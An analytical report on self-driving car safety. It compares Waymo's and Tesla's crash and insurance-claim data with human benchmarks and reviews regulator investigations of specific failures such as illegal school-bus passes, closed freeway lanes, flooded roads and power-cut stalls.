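Judging crashes from operators' descriptions leads to both overcounts and undercounts. Teoh and colleagues probably counted too many Waymo crashes, because federal records mentioned police involvement in only 68 percent of the crashes they considered reportable and 42 percent of the "maybe" cases. But in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the descriptions, and it wrongly classified 7.5 percent of injury crashes as too minor to report because the companies' text never mentioned the injury.

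Jang's preprint describes other ways to misread the federal data. The reports record 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Companies also tow self-driving cars that could be driven but can't resume automated operation, so these counts don't show that self-driving cars suffer worse damage. Waymo lists the operator of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, listed a remote operator. Researchers who select only "none" therefore get almost only Waymo crashes.

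### Empty cars and insurance claims

Driverless cars often travel empty, which prevents injuries regardless of how well the cars drive. In the 64 crashes IIHS examined, 31 of the Waymo cars had nobody inside. Of those 31, 25 were in crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 occupied cars.

Jang examined driverless-car crashes from several companies that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. People were injured in 28 percent of these crashes, but in 44 percent of those where the driverless car had passengers. Similar crashes of human-driven cars injured people 66 percent of the time, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity.

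If all of Waymo's cars had carried passengers and injuries had risen proportionally, its injury rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 percent below the benchmark. Waymo's airbag data support this conclusion, because its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and its rate of airbag crashes was as far below the benchmark as its rate of injury crashes.

Insurance claims provide a different measure because they depend largely on who was responsible. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims with a human benchmark based on more than 500,000 claims. According to figures quoted by Human Progress, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance.

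Even compared only with newer cars, from the 2018 to 2021 model years, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims (Waymo, 2024). Newer vehicles therefore explain little of its advantage. However, Waymo had only two injury claims, both still open at the time. With so few claims, the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be as low as about 70 percent.

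An earlier comparison with Swiss Re's data gives some idea of how professional drivers would do. Trained staff who drove Waymo's cars manually for 14.4 million miles had 0.55 bodily-injury claims per million miles, about half the rate for ordinary drivers. That rate is based on about eight claims, so the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's driverless cars had 0.08 such claims per million miles in the later study.

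### Dawn, dusk and turning

An older study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), seemed to show that self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers under certain conditions. It matched each of 548 crashes of self-driving cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar location, day of the week and time of day.

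The odds that a crash had happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the self-driving cars as for the human-driven ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 10.8. The odds that the vehicle had been turning were about twice as high, and the odds that the crash had happened in rain were a third as high. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggested that changing light might interfere with the sensors and that turning requires the software to interpret more complicated traffic, but their analysis didn't test these explanations.

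They describe the results as a higher frequency of crashes, but an odds ratio without mileage can't show that. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance, 5 of them at dawn or dusk, while self-driving cars have 20 over the same distance, 4 of them at dawn or dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk are 5 to 95 for people and 4 to 16 for self-driving cars, an odds ratio of 4.75. Yet the self-driving cars had fewer crashes at dawn and dusk too, though their advantage was smaller then than at other times.

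Another problem is that the data include crashes of self-driving cars that a person was driving at the time. Of the crashes in which a self-driving car ran into the vehicle ahead, 72 percent happened in manual mode. Also, in the full dataset, which includes cars with supervised driver assistance, only 3.5 percent of automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9 percent of human drivers' crashes. Since the matched crashes happened at similar times of day, the high ratio may partly reflect differences in how the databases define dusk.

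Later studies of driverless cars don't suggest that turning is a particular weakness. The 96 percent reduction in injury crashes at intersections is one of Waymo's largest. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This result depends partly on the language model's labels, and Jang warns that it isn't directly comparable with the earlier study, which matched crashes by conditions and included other kinds of turn.

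None of these studies calculates a crash rate for dawn or dusk. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, but robotaxis may do more of their driving at night.

### Fleets as a test of data volume

If more driving makes a system safer, Waymo's crash rate should have fallen as its fleet gained experience. An example on Waymo's website uses older data, with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these from the current total leaves about 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved, too large a change to be due to chance. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data also found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

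Injury crash rates show less sign of improvement. Waymo's first published comparison, after 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The figure is now 82 percent, after 38 times as much driving. The early estimate was based on few crashes and a different benchmark, so the real improvement may have been larger. Waymo also changed its software and hardware and expanded to new cities during these years. More data may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of these changes.

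Tesla has much more driving data to learn from than Waymo. Its supervised system passed 10 billion miles in May 2026 and was adding about 29 million a day, Carscoops reported. The 10 billion miles are 37 times Waymo's driverless total, and Tesla's customers drive about as far with the system in a day as Waymo's cars do in seven weeks. But Tesla had no driverless fleet comparable to Waymo's.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
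|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Detailed street maps | Yes | No |
| Operating area | Selected parts of certain cities | Wherever customers drive |
| Supervision | No driver in the car, but remote staff can help | The customer must be ready to take over |
| Published driverless mileage | 271.3 million miles | None |

This comparison is strong evidence against the claim that enough miles will make any system ready to drive without supervision. It doesn't show how much data volume helps, because the companies differ in many other ways. Tesla has also taken on a harder task, since its customers' cars must handle nearly any road, while Waymo can choose where to operate.

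Tesla's crash reports are also inconclusive. Its two-seat Cybercab began carrying the public without a driver in Austin in September 2026. Two months later, federal data listed eight Cybercab crashes, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha (2026). Four happened during driverless operation, all below 5 mph and without injuries. The other four involved test cars with a supervising driver, including one that hit another vehicle at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld the descriptions of these four crashes as confidential business information.

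Without knowing the mileage, we can't tell whether four driverless crashes are many or few. The rate is 40 crashes per million miles if the cars drove 100,000 miles, but 2 if they drove 2 million. Most of these crashes would probably not have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. Four supervised crashes over an unknown distance are too little evidence for Soha's conclusion that high speeds are the main obstacle for Tesla's programme.

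Tesla claims 5.5 million miles between major collisions with its supervised system switched on, compared with about 660,000 for American drivers. As Carscoops points out, most of the system's miles are on highways, where crashes are less common. If both human drivers and the system had, for example, 2 major collisions per million miles in cities and 0.5 on highways, a driver who did 60 percent of their driving in cities would have 1.4 per million miles overall, while a system that did 37 percent there would have 1.06. The system would look 25 percent safer only because it drove more on highways.

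Road type alone probably can't explain an eightfold difference. But drivers also prevent crashes by taking over, so the figure is weak evidence of how the system would perform without them.

Waymo's results don't necessarily apply to other driverless fleets. IIHS's data included 41 police-reportable crashes of Cruise cars in driverless operation. Teoh and colleagues thought the Cruise car had probably or possibly been the main contributor in 22 percent of them, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. They didn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they lacked comparable mileage data.

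### What a low average can hide

Waymo argues that its crash rates couldn't be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the difficult situations that people face over a lifetime. This is a good argument about situations that are both fairly common and dangerous. Suppose a situation occurs $f$ times per million miles and a share $q$ of these encounters ends in an injury crash. The injuries from this situation can't exceed the total, so

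$$f q \le 0.67.$$

By the same reasoning, the next table shows how often Waymo's cars could have failed in one type of situation if that situation had caused every crash in the record.

| The situation occurs once in | Encounters in 271.3 million miles | Largest possible share with an injury | Largest possible share with a serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,713 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 1 million miles | 271 | 67% | 1% |
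| 10 million miles | 27 | 100% | 11% |
| 100 million miles | about 3 | 100% | 100% |

For a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles, the total injury rate therefore doesn't rule out a system that injures someone every time. These limits are far too high, since no single rare situation can have caused all of Waymo's crashes, and almost half were front-to-rear collisions. The types of crash are more informative. A car that misinterpreted debris or a closed road might well crash without involving another vehicle, but Waymo's cars had only two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with the 72 that human drivers would have had. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars rarely hurt anyone by driving into something they misinterpreted.

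Still, Waymo's totals could hide a serious weakness. Suppose a situation occurs once in a million miles and leads to an injury crash 1 percent of the time with a human driver but 5 percent of the time with Waymo's software. These three figures are invented.

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| In the rare situation | 3 | 14 |
| In all other driving | 1,021 | 169 |
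| Total | 1,024 | 183 |

The self-driving system is five times as dangerous as a human driver in the rare situation, yet it has 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall. Matching human drivers in that situation would raise the overall reduction only to 83 percent. Nobody could detect that change in the published rates, which vary much more between cities.

The averages also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles to compare. Its main cities get almost no snow, so the figures provide no evidence about driving in snow.

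Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison as well. In IIHS's data, human drivers were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about one over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the human rate would have a one-in-three chance of the same result. At that rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but doesn't report them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a reliable comparison.

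Crash rates also don't include wrong decisions that hurt nobody. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents that included three of its taxis entering a closed construction zone, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have raised its crash rate even if that rate had included freeway driving.

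## Official investigations of failures in rare situations

Official investigations cover some of the wrong decisions that crash rates miss. In the United States, NHTSA investigates possible safety defects and can order a recall. The NTSB can only recommend changes, while the California DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit. In a recall of a driverless fleet, the company usually just sends new software to its cars and files a report with NHTSA. The company writes that report itself, so its account of the cause isn't an independent finding.

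Investigations of single cases include details missing from crash statistics, such as what the system detected, what it did next and whether the failure happened again after a repair. These investigations can't show how often a system fails.

### Two early cases

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away, roughly four times the distance it needed to stop.

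Uber's software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between classes several times. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited one second before reacting, because Uber had added a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

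Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and removed the delay. It sold its self-driving division in 2020, before it could test those changes in a driverless service.

The second case involved Cruise, whose robotaxis were already carrying passengers without a driver. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The software misclassified this as a collision with the side of the car. It was programmed to pull over after such collisions, so the car drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise concluded that an attentive person would have realised that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

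California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay in place after this kind of collision. General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. This case comes closest to a situation new to the whole fleet. The car followed a rule that is sensible for most minor collisions, and any other Cruise car that misclassified the impact the same way would have followed it too.

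### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street and stopped. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off.

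NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

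Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

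So the cars had recognised the bus and begun to yield. The features for making way had existed before without causing the failure, which appeared only when engineers changed the predictions. The fleet had handled school buses acceptably until that update, which introduced the defect in all 3,067 cars.

Waymo's engineers noticed in October that illegal passes had become more frequent, and found the cause. The company began installing a correction on November 5 and finished on November 17, eight weeks after the first incident it knew of. By then, it had received 12 citations for this behaviour, but no car had hit anyone.

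### Whether the school-bus repair held

Waymo said it believed the correction had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district's lawyer complained in a letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 to reassure the district about the software. Those five violations are weak evidence that the repair failed, because installation took another 12 days and the cars involved may still have had the old version.

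The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so. Waymo's cars were still driving in Austin at those times in January. Waymo also worked on the problem by testing two of its cars with seven school buses from different manufacturers in a parking lot, according to a document published by the Oregon Legislature.

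An incident on January 12, 2026, involved a different kind of error. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

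The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an assistant in Michigan replied. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The Waymo car acted on that answer and drove past the bus, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, including the Waymo.

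The software reacted correctly at first, and the car waited until a human assistant gave it false information, so the correction from November didn't necessarily fail here. The incident still revealed a weakness in Waymo's design, because the software is supposed to reject unsafe advice and didn't. The five other drivers show that people also get this situation wrong, although the last of them may have taken the Waymo car's departure as a sign that it was safe to go. The NTSB is still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin.

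On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a repair was adequate. The agency explained that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

The repair evidently didn't end the problem, but it may have made illegal passes rarer. Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and November 17, 2025, and well over 100 million in the following year. Even if the rate of illegal passes per mile had fallen by four-fifths, more than half of the incidents could have come after the repair. NHTSA's statement doesn't give the dates or exact numbers needed to calculate the change.

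Waymo's reply is encouraging because eight months is a long time for a fleet of this size to go without a citation. But those months include the summer holidays, and cars are cited only when a camera or witness records the violation. If nearly all the later incidents happened before March, Waymo may have solved the problem on its second or third attempt.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and within six months its cars were driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

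In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride through a construction zone that month. He said there were signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

In the recall report, Waymo explains that its cars gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. Better perception would address the failure to recognise the zone, but not the wrong priorities of a car that recognises it and still steers between the cones to avoid, say, a slow vehicle ahead. The report doesn't separate the incidents by cause.

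Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. The company began returning to freeways on June 25, according to its recall report, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

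The repair didn't hold. Waymo later reported eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The best-documented incidents happened within five days:

| Date in November 2026 | What Waymo's cars did |
|---|---|
| 5 | Three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
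| 6 | One car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and briefly used the shoulder |
| 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones |

Waymo made changes on November 6 intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The three cars still entered closed lanes on November 9.

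California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the ban is lifted. The company stopped freeway rides everywhere on the day of the ban but continued testing with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

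On November 19, Waymo filed another recall, for 4,488 cars. It had no final repair at the end of the month, so it kept its cars off freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and says none led to a collision or an injury.

It is unclear whether the June repair made such incidents less frequent. The recall reports list 13 incidents from April and May and 11 from October and November, but they do not give freeway mileage. Waymo expanded its California service area in August and extended its freeway service to Austin in September, so its cars may have encountered more closures in the autumn.

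The sequence also shows why learning across a fleet can be slower than a simple calculation suggests. One update removes a shared error from every car only if engineers have correctly identified the error. A closed lane may be marked by a sign at a ramp, a row of cones or a line of police cars across the road. A driver who understands that the road ahead is closed can respond to all three, but software that handles one may still fail at another.

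### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other recall of November 19 concerned people directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a Waymo car stopped at an intersection on May 8 because a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

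In AutoSpies's interpretation, the car "forgot" the officer's instruction. This fits Waymo's statement that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view. The error resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also lost information it had already gathered. Most drivers would assume that an officer who disappears behind a truck still wants them to wait.

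Waymo finished installing a fix on November 6, about six months after the crash. A few weeks without a reported recurrence is too short to tell whether the fix works, because cars rarely encounter an officer directing traffic and lose sight of one even more rarely.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove in anyway. Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that its cars may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

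The car had again detected the hazard. Slowing down is reasonable for a large puddle, and stopping on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision, so the right decision depends on how deep the water is. Cameras and lidar can't easily measure depth because they mostly register the surface.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars but didn't repair the software at once. On the day of the incident, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA noted that Waymo still had to supply a final remedy. The temporary limits don't seem to have been enough, since CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

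Human drivers also often misjudge flooded roads. According to the National Weather Service, more than half of all flood-related drownings in the United States happen when someone drives into dangerous water. Drivers underestimate the depth or the current, and many have never faced the decision before. A self-driving fleet could have an advantage because one car could measure a flooded street and warn all the others. The fleet could also stop operating before a storm, as Waymo now does in some conditions, whereas many people still have to get home.

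### Dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and left many traffic lights dark. Yoshida reported that hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request to remote staff for confirmation. It had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company also said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

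This is therefore the only Waymo case with even a rough success rate. If, for example, 350 cars stalled once each, there was one stall for every 20 successful crossings. One human driver who hesitated that often would be a nuisance, but several hundred cars doing so in the same part of a city can block emergency vehicles.

The cars detected the dark traffic lights and were programmed with the rule for them, but the procedure for confirming it was weak. Waymo responded with an update that alerts its cars to power cuts so that they can cross with less hesitation. Ordinary driving can't show whether the update works when many cars are affected at once. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, an event where large crowds and road closures can also affect many cars simultaneously.

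### Tesla's system in poor visibility and at red lights

NHTSA has investigated similar questions about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), although a human driver shares responsibility for what a car using this system does. In October 2024, the agency opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It wanted to find out whether the system could detect when poor visibility impaired its cameras and respond appropriately.

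Poor visibility causes people to crash too, especially when they don't slow down. A self-driving system can react more consistently than a person only if it detects that its information has become unreliable. Tesla's cars have no radar as a backup. With a supervised system, the driver may also trust the car to cope and look more closely at the road only when it is too late.

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covers traffic violations. NHTSA had 58 reports of cars that ran red lights, drove into oncoming lanes or broke other rules while Tesla's system was on. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases, the car ran a red light and crashed.

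Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, as we would expect if every car shared the same error. NHTSA said Tesla had taken action to correct the problem there. A repair for one intersection removes a known danger but may not help at others with a similar layout.

We can't calculate a failure rate from the 58 reports. Many drivers brake before the car runs the light, and most of them probably never report it. The small number of reports over the billions of miles that Tesla's customers drive with the system therefore doesn't show that failures are rare. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA also opened an investigation into the driverless Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. Its failures would be easier to interpret, because no customer behind the wheel can prevent them.

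### What went wrong most often

In most of these cases, the system detected the important object or condition but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

| Situation | Did the system detect what mattered? | Can people usually handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian with a bicycle, Tempe | Yes, but it kept changing the class | Yes, if they are watching and can see her |
| Person under the car, San Francisco | It detected a collision but misread it | Yes, they would normally stop and check |
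| Stopped school bus | Yes, it slowed or stopped | Often, but illegal passes are common |
| Closed freeway lane | Not always | Probably, if they are sober and attentive |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes, until something blocked the view | Yes |
| Flooded road | Yes | No, many misjudge the depth |
| Dark traffic lights | Yes | Mostly, though traffic becomes slow and disorderly |

Waymo's cars recognised the school buses but passed them illegally because they gave priority to the wrong goal. This supports, at least for Waymo, Wagner and colleagues' view that deciding what to do is now harder than perceiving the scene. It also weakens the argument that more data makes self-driving systems more reliable, because more recordings of school buses wouldn't necessarily have prevented the illegal passes.

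Many of the situations weren't especially rare. Most American drivers have encountered school buses, roadworks and police officers at intersections many times. The systems failed because of particular combinations of circumstances, such as when the software classified the car as blocking a bus, or when an officer was briefly out of sight. People seldom think of these combinations as separate situations, because the scene still means the same thing to them.

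Faster reactions would have helped in Tempe, where Uber had deliberately delayed the car's response, but they would have made hardly any difference in Waymo's cases. The Waymo cars at school buses had stopped or nearly stopped. Consistency made matters worse, because many cars repeated the same mistake. Of the 13 freeway incidents in April and May, 12 happened on two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. A human driver who enters a closed lane may mislead the next driver, but most people will still notice the cones.

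Shared errors are at least easier to trace, and Waymo found the software change behind its school-bus problem within weeks. But incidents are known to have continued after the first measures to address illegal passes, closed lanes and floods. The record is too short to judge whether the repairs for hidden officers and power cuts work.

### The missing human rate

These investigations are a selective sample because they begin with failures and leave out the times Waymo's cars waited correctly for school buses. A robotaxi that passes a school bus illegally can also make national news, while a person who does the same gets a fine at most. Some of the selection favours Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes, but an illegal pass that doesn't cause a crash may go unnoticed unless a camera, a passenger or the company's own monitoring detects it.

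The school-bus cases show how much the missing comparison with human drivers matters. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, which surveys bus drivers, estimates that American drivers illegally pass school buses roughly 40 million times a year. They drive 2.95 trillion miles a year, so this is about 14 illegal passes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have illegally passed about 240 buses in the 18 million miles they drove with the defect. The school districts in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations by Waymo's cars.

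Waymo's cars may therefore have passed fewer school buses per mile than people do, even with the defect, but the comparison is too rough to establish this. The 25 violations are only those recorded in two cities, whereas the national estimate is based on what bus drivers saw. Robotaxis may also encounter fewer school buses per mile than other cars, because they often drive in city centres and at night.

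A fair comparison would count encounters instead of miles. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and the company's engineers had tracked how often its own cars did so. The recall report gives neither figure. There may be no good figure for how often human drivers enter closed freeway lanes. About 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones, but many of these crashes happen in lanes that are open to traffic, and nobody counts the drivers who enter a closed lane and leave it without crashing.

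External cameras on school buses could provide the evidence. The bus in the January incident had several. A school district could review a few months of footage, count how many human drivers and how many Waymo cars met a stopped bus, and calculate what share of each group drove past.
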